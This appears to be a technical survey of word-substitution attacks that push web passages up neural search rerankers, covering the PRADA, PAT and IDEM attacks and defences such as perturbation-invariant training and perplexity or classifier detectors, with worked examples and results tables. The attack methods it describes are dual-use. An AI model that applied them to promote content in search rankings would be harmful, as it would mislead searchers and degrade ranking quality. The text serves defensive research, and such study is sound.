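# Defending neural rerankers against word-substitution promotion attacks

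## How word substitution promotes a document, and how defences are measured

A neural reranker is a model that orders search results. It takes the query with one candidate document at a time and scores how well the document answers the query. Sorting the candidates by score gives the list that the user sees. These rerankers are accurate but easy to mislead. Swapping a few words of a page for synonyms can often move it up the list, even though the page answers the query no better than before. Researchers call this a word-substitution attack. It descends from older web spam, in which site owners filled their pages with repeated keywords, but it is harder to notice because the altered page still reads more or less like ordinary prose.

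### From a query to a ranked list

Running a large neural network over millions of documents for each query would take too much computation, so search engines work in two stages. A fast first search fetches perhaps 100 or 1,000 candidates, commonly using BM25, a formula that scores a document by the query words it contains. The neural reranker then reorders only those candidates.

Nogueira and Cho (2019), in *Passage Re-ranking with BERT*, built the reranker that most later work on attack and defence takes as its model. They started with BERT, a language model that Google had trained on general text, and trained it further on queries paired with passages that people had marked as relevant. *Learning Representations and Agents for Information Retrieval* (2019) describes how the reranker works. The query and passage enter the network as one sequence of at most 512 tokens (words or pieces of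 words), with at most 64 for the query. BERT condenses the pair into a single vector, and a one-layer network converts that vector into the probability that the passage is relevant. Training raises this probability for relevant passages and lowers it for others.

The network processes the query and passage together, so every word of one can interact with every word of the other, which is why the model is called a cross-encoder. This requires one full pass of the network per candidate. More importantly here, the model scores each passage independently. An attacker who edits one passage therefore changes only that passage's score, and needs to raise it above the scores of competing passages.

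Take the query "how long does cooked rice last in the fridge" and three candidates, with scores invented for the illustration.

| Document | Text | Score | Score after an edit to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Cooked rice keeps for four to six days in the refrigerator. | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| B | Put leftover rice in the fridge in a sealed box and eat it within the week. | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| C | Dry rice in our steel canister keeps for months. | 0.58 | 0.67 |

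The reranker correctly ranks A first, B second and C third. C is an advertisement for a storage tin and contains no information about cooked rice. The last column is for the attack described below.

*Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework* (2026) still treats cross-encoders as the standard for high-precision matching, although large language models now do some of the same work. Switching to these larger models would not remove the problem. In *Are LLMs Reliable Rankers?*, Xing, Li and colleagues (2025) used short, natural-sounding insertions to promote chosen items in rankings produced by several large language models.

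### The attack, stated exactly

Write a document d as a sequence of M words, w₁ to w_M. Each word w has a synonym set S(w), which contains w itself. The attacker may replace any word by a member of its synonym set, at no more than a share ε of the positions. The documents within the attacker's reach are then

B(d, ε) = { d′ = (w′₁, …, w′_M) : every w′ₘ is in S(wₘ), and w′ₘ ≠ wₘ for at most ε·M positions }.

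If f(q, d) is the reranker's score for document d on query q, the attacker wants a d′ in B(d, ε) that satisfies f(q, d′) > f(q, d) and means the same as d to a human reader. The limit ε·M is the attack budget. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) defined the attack this way in *Certified Robustness to Word Substitution Ranking Attack for Neural Ranking Models*, and the later work on training defences adopted their definition. The definition is narrow because the attacker cannot add, delete or move words, or change the query.

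Document C has nine words, so a budget of ε = 0.2 allows only one change (0.2 × 9 = 1.8, rounded down). The attacker replaces "keeps" with "lasts". The sentence still means the same thing, but it now echoes a word in the query, and its score rises from 0.58 to 0.67. This moves C, an advertisement, into second place and pushes B, which has usable advice, down to third.

If each word has three synonyms and the attacker may change only one word, C has just 27 altered versions, and a defender could check them all. If the attacker may change every word, C has 4⁹ = 262,144 versions including the original, and a 58-word passage has about 8 × 10³⁴, which is too many to test a reranker against each one.

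The requirement that the meaning stay the same has no formula of its own, so the synonym set approximates it. How well this works depends on how the set is built. In the certification study, Wu and colleagues suggest building it from GloVe, a published collection of word vectors in which words used in similar contexts lie close together. Antonyms often occur in similar contexts too, so other work prefers "counter-fitted" vectors, which are adjusted with dictionary knowledge to pull synonyms together and push antonyms apart.

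### PRADA, the standard opponent

The attack that defence studies most often use as their test is PRADA, from Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *PRADA*. Its attacker sees neither the reranker's weights nor its scores, and can only send queries and observe the order of the results. From those observed rankings the attacker trains a surrogate, a copy that imitates the target. The surrogate shows which words of the document have the most influence on its position, and the attacker replaces these with near-synonyms one at a time, keeping a replacement only if the real reranker then places the document higher. (On a live search engine this last check would presumably mean republishing the page and waiting for the engine to index it again, a cost that the experiments leave out.)

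Most of the measurements come from MS MARCO, a pair of public test collections built around queries to Microsoft's Bing search engine. The document collection has about 3.21 million web pages averaging 1,129 words, and the passage collection has about 8.84 million extracts averaging 58 words. Wu and colleagues drew 200 queries from each, reranked the top 100 candidates with BERT, and attacked nine documents per query, one from each block of ten between ranks 11 and 100. They did not attack the top ten because those documents have little room to rise.

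PRADA could change up to 50 words in a document or 20 in a passage. On average, it changed 4.0% of the words in documents and 7.8% in passages. The passage limit is loose, since 20 words is about a third of an average passage, but the attack changed far fewer words than the limit allowed.

Wu and colleagues report in the certification study that PRADA succeeded for 96.7% of the attacked documents and 91.4% of the attacked passages against an undefended BERT reranker. They use these figures, which match those in the original attack paper, as the baseline for judging defences. "Succeeded" has a weak meaning here, as the next part explains.

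In one example, PRADA moved a page about the government of Japan from rank 60 to rank 35 for the odd query "government does do". Some of the word replacements were good, such as "currently" for "today" and "helpful" for "useful". Others were poor: the pronoun for the constitution that "awards the vote" changed from "it" to "he", and a question about what government Japan has came out as "did japan has".

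Human ratings were also mixed. Three raters compared altered and original documents for 40 queries. On a five-point scale for grammar, they gave the altered documents an average of 3.23 and the originals 3.50. They judged 85% of the altered documents to be unaltered, against 88% of the originals. For preserved meaning, the altered documents averaged only 1.37 out of 2, where 2 means full agreement with the original and 1 means partial agreement. PRADA's documents therefore pass fairly well as ordinary web text, but they preserve the original meaning less well than the formal definition requires.

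Wu and colleagues also tried keyword stuffing, in which they overwrote a run of words with repeated query terms. This promoted 99.5% of the attacked passages, a higher success rate than synonym substitution achieved, but human raters judged only 6% of the stuffed documents to be unaltered. Synonym substitution appeals to attackers because it is nearly as effective and harder for people to spot.

*One Word is Enough* (Karmakar, Saha and colleagues, 2026), which comes from outside the group that designed PRADA, tested the attack against two rerankers on 97 queries from TREC Deep Learning, an annual evaluation that uses the MS MARCO passages. The test gave the attack direct access to the target's internals instead of using a surrogate, which made the attacker stronger than the original one. Against BERT, the attack changed 12% to 14% of the words and succeeded about 97% of the time, with an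 average rise of 18 to 20 places. Against monoT5, a reranker built on a different language model, it succeeded 60% to 70% of the time, with an average rise of 7 to 12 places. Both rerankers are vulnerable, but the success rates above 90% apply to BERT, not to neural rerankers in general.

The same experiments show how much a very small budget buys. Karmakar and colleagues took the single word that best represents the query and put it in place of the most similar word in the passage. This one substitution raised the passage in 31% to 38% of cases on BERT and 46% to 54% on monoT5, by an average of two to seven places. (Strictly, it falls outside the definition above, because nothing guarantees that the most similar word in the passage is a synonym.)

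Restricting an attacker to synonyms makes the attack much weaker. In *BERT Rankers are Brittle*, Wang, Lyu and Anand (2022) let an attacker with full access to the model add any three tokens to the start of a passage. On average, this moved passages from below rank 50 into the top three. Many of the chosen tokens were query words, but names of natural disasters such as "tornadoes" also worked across unrelated queries. A defence that withstands synonym substitution may therefore still fail against attacks that add arbitrary tokens.

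### What the measures count

Two things need measuring: how well the reranker orders results when nobody interferes, and how much an attack disturbs that order.

The usual measure of ranking quality is mean reciprocal rank over the top ten results (MRR@10). Each query scores 1 divided by the rank of its first relevant document, or 0 if no relevant document is in the top ten, and MRR@10 is the average score over all queries. It measures clean effectiveness when the lists contain no manipulated documents, and the literature calls it robust MRR when they do.

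The absolute values look low, partly for reasons that have little to do with the reranker. According to *Investigating the Successes and Failures of BERT for Passage Re-Ranking* (2019), the MS MARCO development set has on average one passage marked as relevant per query, and unmarked passages may also be relevant. About 1,242 of its 6,980 queries have no marked passage among the candidates, so even a perfect reranker could score at most about 0.82. Differences between two rerankers on the same queries are therefore more informative than either value alone.

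A simpler measure is the attack success rate, the share of attacked documents that rank higher after the edit than before, averaged over the queries. The size of the rise does not affect the rate, so a document that climbs from rank 90 to 89 counts as much as one that climbs from 90 to 1, although no user would notice the smaller move. Wu and colleagues quote click figures in the certification study that show how much attention goes to the top results. The first result on a page draws about 36.4% of clicks, the second 12.5% and the tenth 2.2%. Karmakar and colleagues measured an average rise of 18 to 20 places on BERT, which would take a document from rank 60 to about rank 40, still far below the results readers look at. They point out that such a rise can matter in a longer pipeline, where a later stage receives only the upper part of the list.

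Location square deviation measures how far an attack moves documents in a ranked list. It compares each document's position before and after the attack and averages the differences over the whole list, including unaltered documents that moved down to make room. *Perturbation-Invariant Adversarial Training for Neural Ranking Models* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports it as a percentage. The measure works best for comparing defences on the same lists.

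The measures give different results for the rice example. C was the only attacked document and it rose, so the success rate is 100%. The positions of A, B and C changed by 0, 1 and 1, an average displacement of two thirds of a place. The reciprocal rank stayed at 1 because A, the relevant document, is still first. If C had also passed A, the reciprocal rank would have dropped to 0.5.

Liu and colleagues attacked nine passages in each of 1,000 lists ranked by an undefended BERT. The attack success rate was 92.1% and the displacement was 32.3%. MRR@10 fell from 0.3831 on clean lists to 0.3225 on attacked ones, a loss of about 16%. That loss is much smaller than one might expect from the success rate, but it is more worrying. All the attacked passages started below rank 10, and editing one passage doesn't change the scores of the others, so MRR@10 can fall only if some attacked passages overtook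 a relevant passage in the top ten and so reached the first page of results. A defence that lowered the success rate by stopping one-place rises, but not the few large jumps, would achieve very little.

### Three answers

Researchers have tried three defences. Perturbation-invariant training includes manipulated documents in the reranker's training data so that a substitution no longer changes the ranking. A detector is a separate model or rule that checks for signs of manipulation and removes suspect documents before the reranker scores them. Certification replaces the reranker's score for a document with its average score over many randomly altered copies. With this averaged score, it is sometimes possible to prove that no permitted substitution can lift a document from below rank K into the top K.

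These approaches differ in how much they worsen ranking on clean queries and in what they assume about the attacker. Worse ranking of honest pages affects every user, even when there is no attack. Training depends on future attacks resembling those in the training data, detection depends on the attack leaving a recognisable trace, and the first certificates for rankers depend on the attacker using only a synonym list that the defender also has. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) call this last assumption unrealistic in *RobustMask*. Some attackers no longer need a synonym list at all. *VerTox* (2026) treats word substitution as the early form of the attack and trains a language model to write the misleading document itself.

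## Training the ranker so that substitutions do not change the order

Adversarial training tries to fix the weakness in the reranker itself. Engineers attack their own model and train it on the results until the substitutions stop working. If this succeeds, the search engine needs no extra component, the reranker runs as fast as before, and nobody has to judge whether a particular page is manipulated. Avoiding that judgment is an advantage against synonym attacks, since human raters rarely spotted PRADA's changes.

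A ranker trained on manipulated documents could learn only that they are still irrelevant. Liu and colleagues developed perturbation-invariant adversarial training, which has the stricter aim of keeping each document at the position it held before the attack. Their results are the best evidence for defence by training, and their tests of simpler methods help show where the improvement comes from.

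### Simpler ways to train

The simplest method, random synonym augmentation, involves no attacker. Following the certification study by Wu and colleagues, Liu and colleagues added two copies of each document with randomly chosen synonyms, changing as many words as PRADA would, and trained the reranker on the enlarged collection. PRADA's success rate against BERT fell from 92.1% to 63.2%.

That is a large effect for such a crude method. The extra copies more likely helped by making BERT less sensitive to wording in general than by showing it the version an attacker would choose. A 58-word passage with three synonyms per word has about 34 million versions in which exactly four words differ, so two random copies will almost never include the attacker's.

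Training on harmless rewording does not always help this much. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, had a language model paraphrase every training passage and trained a reranker to give each paraphrase nearly the same score as its original. They then attacked the reranker by swapping tokens in an irrelevant passage until it ranked first. The attack succeeded 98.3% of the time with the paraphrase training and 97.9% without it. Their attack was much less restricted than PRADA, so the two results don't conflict, but a model can evidently learn to handle natural paraphrases and still be vulnerable to adversarial ones.

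Plain adversarial training replaces the random copies with documents that a real attack has produced. The ordinary training procedure then treats each manipulated passage as another irrelevant passage that should score below the relevant one. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, this lowered PRADA's success rate against BERT to 55.1%. That is only eight percentage points better than random synonyms, even though it requires first running the attack on many training passages.

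A third method avoids words altogether. A language model converts each token into a vector of numbers, called its embedding, before doing anything else with it. The trainer can work out how a small change to these vectors would affect the training loss, which is the number that training tries to reduce. The fast gradient sign method moves the vectors x a small distance ε in the direction that increases the loss L:

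x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL).

The model then trains on x′ as well as x. This needs neither a synonym list nor a search for good substitutions. However, x′ usually corresponds to no actual word, so the model is trained against changes that an attacker could not type.

In search, the method has improved first-stage retrievers on ordinary queries and on queries with typos. Tamber and colleagues point out that this earlier work aimed to improve ranking, not resistance to attack. When they tried a closely related method on a reranker, it made attacks only a little harder. Attacks that used the model's gradients to pick replacement tokens needed 76 swaps on average instead of 62, and attacks that took replacements from a language model needed 91 instead of 88.

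### Splitting the error in two

Plain adversarial training relies on relevance labels alone, and for most passages there are none. Liu and colleagues found a way round this in earlier work on classifiers. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, studied models that sort inputs into two classes, and they separated two reasons why such a model can fail under attack. Either it gives the original input the wrong label anyway, or it gives the right label but the input lies so close to the dividing line that a permitted change carries it across. They call the rates of these failures natural error and boundary error. The total is the robust error:

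R_rob = R_nat + R_bdy.

A toy example in their paper shows why reducing one part can increase the other. It divides the line from 0 to 1 into narrow stripes with alternating labels and lets the attacker move any point by the width of a stripe. A classifier that matches the stripes exactly makes no natural errors, but the attacker can push every point into a neighbouring stripe, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that labels every point positive is wrong half the time, but no attack can change its output, so its robust error stays at 50%.

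The TRADES training method minimises the sum of two terms. The first compares the model's output with the correct label. The second compares the model's outputs for the original and altered inputs, without using the label. On image classification, TRADES gave about 57% accuracy under attack, while the earlier defences cited in the TRADES paper reached at most about 47%. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) gives the second term as a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, and also applies it to examples whose only labels come from an ordinarily trained model. *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (2024) concerns classifiers that look more robust after this training than they are.

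To carry the idea over to ranking, Liu and colleagues replace class labels with positions. Write π_f(q, d) for the position that reranker f gives document d on query q, and π_y(q, d) for the position that d deserves. Natural ranking error is the share of documents in the wrong place:

R_nat(f) = E[ 1{π_f(q, d) ≠ π_y(q, d)} ],

where 1{…} equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise, and E is the average over documents. A document counts towards boundary ranking error if it is in the right place but some permitted version d′ in B(d, ε) would rank at least one place higher. The two again add up to the robust error.

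Suppose the reranker puts the three rice documents in the correct order A, B, C, and only C has synonym substitutions that would raise its rank. The natural error is then 0, and the boundary error and the robust error are both one third.

Boundary error is hard to measure on real data because it depends on the position each document deserves, and MS MARCO gives no order for its unmarked passages. The central theorem of Liu and colleagues removes this dependence:

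R_bdy(f) ≤ E[ max over d′ in B(d, ε) of 1{π_f(q, d′) ≠ π_f(q, d)} ].

The right-hand side is the share of documents that some permitted change can move. The inequality holds because any document d that counts towards boundary error has some d′ that ranks above it. That d′ has a different position from d, so d also counts on the right. The right-hand side does not include the deserved position π_y and compares the reranker only with itself, so any unlabelled passage can be used for training. If no permitted change moves any document, the right-hand side is zero and the reranker is perturbation-invariant.

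The theorem is a good reason to try the method, but it does not guarantee that the method works. Liu and colleagues argue that the bound is tight because it exceeds the true boundary error by no more than the natural error. But their natural error counts every document that is not in exactly the right place. In a list of 100, one document ranked too high puts every document it overtakes one place too low, so the natural error of any real reranker is probably close to 1. Two shares can never differ by more than 1, so a limit close to 1 barely restricts the gap between the bound and the true boundary error.

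The step from the theorem to the training procedure is also unproven. A count of moved documents changes in jumps, but training needs a quantity that changes smoothly. Zhang and colleagues proved that their smooth penalty bounds a classifier's error, but Liu and colleagues choose smooth penalties for rankings by analogy, without a matching proof. The theorem's maximum also covers every permitted version of a document, whereas training uses only the version PRADA finds. The case for the method therefore depends on the experiment.

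### The loss, worked through

The training loss has the same two-part form as TRADES:

L = λ · L_nat + (1 − λ) · L_adv.

L_nat is the usual loss for training a reranker. With one relevant passage d⁺ and several irrelevant passages d⁻, it is

L_nat = −log [ e^f(q, d⁺) / ( e^f(q, d⁺) + Σ e^f(q, d⁻) ) ],

which is small when the relevant passage scores well above the others. L_adv measures how much the attack disturbs the order of the list. The weight λ, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between them.

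This example reuses the rice documents with new invented scores, which have not been converted into probabilities. On the clean list, A scores 3, B scores 2 and C scores 0. The attack raises C's score to 2.5, above B's. A is the relevant document, so L_nat on the clean list is 0.35.

Plain adversarial training would put the altered C into the same formula, which raises the loss to 0.68 and so pushes C's score down. But the formula only sums over the irrelevant passages, so it gives the same result whether B or C comes second. Perturbation-invariant training adds a term that depends on the order, and Liu and colleagues tried three versions of it.

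The KL version converts the scores into shares that add up to 1 by dividing each document's e^score by the sum of e^score over the list.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share before the attack | 0.705 | 0.259 | 0.035 |
| Share after the attack | 0.506 | 0.186 | 0.307 |

The KL divergence is each document's share before the attack times the logarithm of (share before ÷ share after), summed over the documents. Here it is about 0.24, and it would be 0 if the attack changed no scores.

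**ListMLE** uses the probability of the original order A, B, C under the new scores. This is the chance of getting that order when the list is filled from the top by repeatedly drawing one of the remaining documents with probability proportional to e^score. With the clean scores, the chance of drawing A first is 0.705 and the chance of then drawing B ahead of C is 0.881, so the order has probability 0.621. With the attacked scores, the two chances are 0.506 and 0.378, and the probability falls to 0.191. The loss is the negative logarithm of this probability, which rises from 0.48 to 1.65.

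The **ListNet** version uses the same drawing procedure but considers every possible order, not just the original one. It then takes the KL divergence between the probabilities of all the orders after the attack and before it. The example has six orders, and the divergence is about 0.89. A list of 100 documents has about 10¹⁵⁸ orders, so any practical implementation needs a shortcut. ListMLE is faster to train for this reason.

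With λ = 0.5, the total loss in the example is 0.30 using the KL term and 1.00 using ListMLE. Training adjusts the reranker's weights to reduce this total, which brings the altered C's score closer to the score C had before the alteration.

L_nat has to stay in the sum because a useless reranker can satisfy the order-preserving term. A reranker that gave every document the same score would have a KL term of zero whatever the attacker did, but it could not rank documents by relevance.

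Liu and colleagues expected the two list-based versions to work better than KL divergence. They reasoned that when an attack moves a document from the bottom of the list to the top, every other document moves down only one place. Most of the list keeps its order, so the KL divergence may stay modest even though the change matters a great deal to users.

In the example, the attack adds 0.33 to the ListMLE loss at the draw for first place, because C now competes more strongly with A. It adds another 0.85 at the draw for second place, where C has overtaken B. The KL term includes the 0.33, less a small correction, but nothing corresponding to the 0.85. In a list of 100, a document that starts at the bottom takes part in 99 of these draws, and the ListMLE loss sums the penalties from all of them. If the attack had lifted C to 3.5, above A as well, the KL term would be 0.63 and the ListMLE loss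 2.81.

Part of this difference is a matter of scale, since a smaller λ would also make the KL term count for more. But changing the weight would not fix KL's weak response to changes low in the list, where the shares are close to zero. For example, if ten documents have scores from 9 down to 0 and the last one rises to 1.5, past its neighbour, the ListMLE loss rises by about 1.1 and the KL term by less than 0.001. Most attacked pages start far down the list, where the KL term does little to stop them from climbing.

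### Results against PRADA

To make training data, Liu and colleagues took 100,000 queries, a tenth of those available. For each query, they used PRADA, with its usual limit of 20 words, to alter ten passages not marked as relevant, which gave about a million altered passages in all. They set λ to 0.5.

The test used 1,000 other queries, with nine attacked passages in each list as before. The results for BERT were as follows.

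| Training | Attack success rate | MRR@10 under attack | Displacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.1% | 0.3225 | 32.3% |
| Random synonyms | 63.2% | 0.3315 | 18.9% |
| Plain adversarial | 55.1% | 0.3451 | 15.6% |
| Invariance, KL | 41.2% | 0.3686 | 9.4% |
| Invariance, ListMLE | 38.3% | 0.3705 | 7.9% |
| Invariance, ListNet | 36.1% | 0.3728 | 7.2% |

(The study also includes a certified defence, but measures its success rate in a different way.)

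The ListNet version did best on all three measures. Its MRR@10 under attack, 0.3728, is only about 3% below the 0.3831 that ordinary BERT achieves without an attack. The list-based versions beat KL, as Liu and colleagues predicted, but by only three to five percentage points of success rate. Moving from plain adversarial training to any of the invariance losses gained at least 14 points. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from comparing the reranker with its own clean ranking, rather than from the exact form of the comparison.

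The pattern also holds for rankers other than BERT. On PROP, a similar model with additional pre-training for search, plain adversarial training reduced the attack success rate from 90.3% to 51.2%, and ListNet reduced it to 35.0%. On ConvKNRM, an older and smaller neural ranker, the rate fell from 95.1% to 61.3% and 48.3%, respectively. ListNet was the better defence on both models, although ConvKNRM remained much easier to attack.

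Liu and colleagues also varied λ between 0.2 and 0.8. Near 0.8, the reranker lost much of its robustness and gained hardly any clean effectiveness. Near 0.2, it lost clean effectiveness and became only slightly more robust. At the default of 0.5, clean ranking was no worse than with ordinary training, which is unusual for a defence of this kind.

A plot of BERT's internal representations of the 100 candidates for a single query provides further evidence. After plain adversarial training, some attacked passages had moved away from their originals and towards the relevant passage. After training with ListMLE, the attacked passages stayed close to their originals. This fits the theory, but the plot is two-dimensional and covers only one query, so it is more an illustration than a test.

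### What a 36% success rate means

About three of the nine attacked passages in each list still rose after ListNet training, compared with about eight before. A defender would not consider that safe, because if attempts succeeded independently, someone with three pages to promote would move at least one of them up 74% of the time.

The 36% rate overstates the remaining danger because it counts even a rise of one place. Scores in the middle of a list are often close together, so almost any edit will move a passage slightly. If the substitutions only changed the scores at random, about half of the passages that moved would move up, so some of the 36% may be due to chance. Even BM25, which has no neural network, ranked 56.4% of the passages higher after PRADA had altered them to fool BERT.

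Displacement and MRR@10 give a better idea of the damage than the success rate does. Displacement fell by 78%, compared with 61% for the success rate, which suggests that the passages that still rise don't rise as far. At the top of the list, the attack lowered MRR@10 by 0.0606 for ordinary BERT and by 0.0164 for the ListNet version (from 0.3892 on clean lists), a reduction in the loss of about 73%. Training therefore prevented most of the harm that users would notice, but the remaining loss means that some attacked passages still reached the top ten.

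A more serious reservation is that PRADA generated both the training examples and the test attacks, with the same limit of 20 words. The 36% therefore measures resistance to an attack that the defender had anticipated in detail, not the most an attacker could achieve. It also matters whether PRADA attacked each trained reranker afresh. Wu and colleagues had already objected in the certification study that training covers only some of the possible substitutions, so a more sophisticated attack may eventually break the defense. Liu and colleagues, a separate team, add in *RobustMask* that a defender in practice does not know how the attacker will choose the substitutions.

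These objections limit what the experiment can prove, but they apply to all the trained defences in the table. Random augmentation, plain adversarial training and the invariance losses faced the same kind of attack, and the differences between them are large, so the result is still strong as a comparison of training methods.

### Replication and later work

The figures come from one experiment on one passage collection, by a team that shares several members with the designers of PRADA. The agreement across three rerankers is reassuring, but no other group appears to have published a replication or checked how much the figures depend on details such as the synonym list or the choice of training queries.

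In January 2026, Karmakar and colleagues reported that the best of their single-word attacks succeeded up to 91% of the time on BERT and monoT5. They present this as a reason to develop defences. Some of their attacks insert a word instead of replacing one, and it is unknown whether perturbation-invariant training would stop these, because its training examples contain only replacements.

The nearest successor on the defence side is the work of Tamber and colleagues, published in February 2026. They trained a newer and larger reranker, built on the language model Qwen3-0.6B, with a related but simpler penalty. For each training passage they make one hostile edit and penalise the reranker if the edited passage scores higher than the original:

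penalty = max(0, f(q, d′) − f(q, d))².

Like the method of Liu and colleagues, this penalty compares the reranker's output with its own output on the clean text, so it needs no relevance label. But it depends on the score of one passage rather than the order of the list. In the rice example, C gains 2.5 points, so the penalty is 6.25, and it would be the same if C had not overtaken any other passage.

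Their test was much harsher than PRADA. The attacker starts with a passage that human assessors rated irrelevant and succeeds only if that passage reaches first place. The attacker may make up to 512 edits, and the replacements need not be synonyms. At each step the search tries 256 altered versions and keeps the best 16. The table shows the results for two attacks, with the average number of edits in brackets, counting each failed attempt as 512.

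| Training | Swaps chosen with the model's gradients | Swaps suggested by a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.9% (62) | 93.8% (88) |
| Penalty on gradient-chosen swaps | 88.3% (178) | 91.4% (111) |
| Four methods combined | 94.5% (151) | 92.4% (116) |

Training made the attacks require more edits but rarely stopped them. The number of edits nearly tripled for the kind of swap that the reranker had trained on. The increase was much smaller for swaps suggested by a language model, which produce more readable text and are closer to synonym substitution.

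These success rates are far worse than 36%, but the two experiments measure different things. In one example from Tamber and colleagues, a passage about trees reaches first place for a query about whether caffeine is a narcotic. This takes 128 swaps, after which the second half of the passage is about coffee poisoning. An attacker allowed to change that much is in effect writing a new passage. Under PRADA's limit of 20 words, most of these attacks would have failed even against the untrained reranker. Tamber and colleagues did not test PRADA's synonym substitutions, and they list this as a limitation. Their results therefore neither confirm nor contradict those of Liu and colleagues.

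One of their side experiments affects how to read the earlier figures. They trained a first-stage retriever against simple edits such as misspelt, repeated and deleted words, then attacked it. A search of up to 128 steps succeeded 9% of the time, compared with 72% against the model without this training. With up to 512 steps and a wider search at each step, the attack succeeded 78% of the time against the same trained retriever. PRADA keeps only one version of the document as it searches, so it is far less thorough than either of these attacks. A more thorough search with the same synonyms and the same 20-word limit would probably get more than 36% of passages past the reranker that Liu and colleagues trained, but nobody has yet measured how many more.

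## Detecting manipulated documents and removing them before ranking

Detecting a manipulated document is, in principle, easier than training a reranker to withstand every altered version an attacker might find, because a detector only has to notice that someone has tampered with the text. Filtering leaves the reranker unchanged, so the honest documents that remain keep their scores and relative order. Engineers can retrain the detector when a new attack appears without changing the reranker, and one detector can protect several rerankers.

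The case for filtering before ranking is strongest when the detector looks only at the document. Its result for a page is then the same for every search, so the search engine could compute it once, when it indexes the page, and store it. Checking all 8.84 million MS MARCO passages this way would take as many detector runs as checking 1,000 candidates per query for 8,840 queries. This works only if manipulation can be detected from the text alone.

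### The benchmark and its three attacks

Most of the evidence comes from Chen, He and colleagues' *Defense of Adversarial Ranking Attack in Text Retrieval* (2023). They built a public collection of manipulated MS MARCO passages by attacking a cross-encoder based on MiniLM, a compact relative of BERT. For each query, they took three random passages ranked between 51 and 1,000 and altered each with a different attack. They kept an altered passage only if the reranker placed it higher than the original. This gave 143,897 manipulated passages for training, 10,079 for tuning and 10,065 for testing, each paired with its original.

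Of the three attacks, only PRADA replaces words. PAT and IDEM add text, so they fall outside the formal definition of word substitution, but a search engine would have to deal with them too.

PAT puts a short string of trigger words at the start of a passage. It searches for words that raise the passage's score on a surrogate reranker, and it uses BERT to favour strings that are fluent and fit the passage.

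*Towards Imperceptible Document Manipulations against Neural Ranking Models* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2023) introduces IDEM, an attack that inserts a whole sentence into a document and is designed to avoid the clumsy wording of earlier attacks. IDEM gives BART, a language model that can fill gaps in text, the query followed by "It is known that", a blank, and the document. BART fills the blank with words that connect the query to the document. For the rice tin advertisement, it might produce "cooked rice lasts for several days in the fridge". The sentence is grammatical because BART is only completing a text. IDEM collects up to 500 of these sentences, each at most 12 words long, and tries every one at each sentence boundary. Only then does it use the ranking score. It scores each version for relevance, using a surrogate, and for coherence with the surrounding text, and keeps the one with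 the best combination.

IDEM is also the most effective of the three attacks. In its designers' tests, it moved 87.4% of passages ranked 51 to 100 into the top ten, compared with 30.6% for PAT and 3.5% for PRADA. PRADA raised 77.9% of the passages, but rarely far enough for users to see them. A detector that catches only PRADA would therefore stop only the least harmful of the three.

### Four kinds of detector

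The oldest kind of detector is a keyword spam score, which is high for documents that heavily use a few words that are rare in other documents. The version in the benchmark dates from 2008.

The second kind uses perplexity, which measures how badly a language model predicts a text. For a document with N tokens, w₁ to w_N, it is

PPL(d) = exp[ −(1/N) · Σ log p(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁) ],

where p is the probability that the model gives each token after seeing the ones before it. A perplexity of 37 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it had been choosing among 37 equally likely tokens. Chen and colleagues calculated it with GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, and removed documents above a threshold.

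The third kind of detector checks grammar. It uses RoBERTa, a language model similar to BERT, trained on English sentences labeled as acceptable or unacceptable. It flags documents with low acceptability scores as manipulated.

None of these three detectors learns from examples of the attacks; engineers only choose the threshold. The fourth kind is a BERT or RoBERTa classifier trained to tell the manipulated passages from their originals. Chen and colleagues tested one version that receives only the document and another that also receives the query.

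### Why synonyms leave a trace

Synonyms don't always fit equally well into the same sentence. People say "strong tea", not "powerful tea", and a replacement verb may need a different form or preposition. PRADA's "did japan has" is an error of this kind. A language model assigns low probability to tokens that fit badly.

A few improbable tokens are enough to raise a passage's perplexity. Suppose an attacker changes five words in a 58-word passage, about the share PRADA usually changes, and each change makes the text 1,000 times less probable. If each word is one token, the perplexity rises by a factor of 1000^(5/58), or about 1.8, so a passage that started at 37 would end at about 67.

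The measured rise is larger. The first column below comes from the IDEM experiments on passages ranked 51 to 100. The other two come from *Led to Mislead* (Bigdeli, Khosrojerdi and colleagues, 2026), which tested the same attacks three years later.

| Text | Perplexity, 2023 | Perplexity, 2026 | Acceptability, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 37.3 | 45.1 | 0.8 |
| PRADA | 94.4 | 118.4 | 0.5 |
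| PAT | 50.9 | 54.7 | 0.5 |
| IDEM | 36.4 | 43.7 | 0.7 |

The two groups used different samples, so the absolute values differ, but PRADA multiplies perplexity by about 2.5 in both. IDEM leaves it slightly lower than before. (A fluent, predictable sentence lowers the average for the whole passage.)

People can also notice the damage, at least when they are looking for it. In the IDEM study, computer science students who understood ranking attacks marked documents as normal or attacked. They marked PRADA's documents as normal 45% of the time and untouched ones 69% of the time. In the original PRADA study, the figures were 85% for PRADA's documents and 88% for untouched ones. The IDEM test used only 32 documents per attack, so the exact figures are uncertain, but they suggest that PRADA's changes are easier to notice than the original study implied.

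### Accuracy on single documents

In the simpler of the benchmark's two tests, the detector judges one document at a time. Half the documents are manipulated, so guessing would be 50% accurate. The table shows accuracy when Chen and colleagues trained the detector, or set its threshold, on the same attack they tested it against. In this test, the classifiers receive only the document.

| Detector | PRADA | PAT | IDEM |
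|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword spam score | 50.0% | 59.0% | 69.8% |
| Perplexity | 76.0% | 59.9% | 52.1% |
| Acceptability | 81.1% | 80.6% | 59.2% |
| BERT classifier | 95.0% | 99.5% | 95.6% |
| RoBERTa classifier | 99.8% | 99.9% | 96.9% |

The keyword score doesn't help against PRADA, which changes words without repeating keywords. It works better against IDEM, whose inserted sentences tend to repeat query words. Perplexity works better against PRADA than against IDEM, because IDEM's sentences are fluent and PRADA's substitutions are not.

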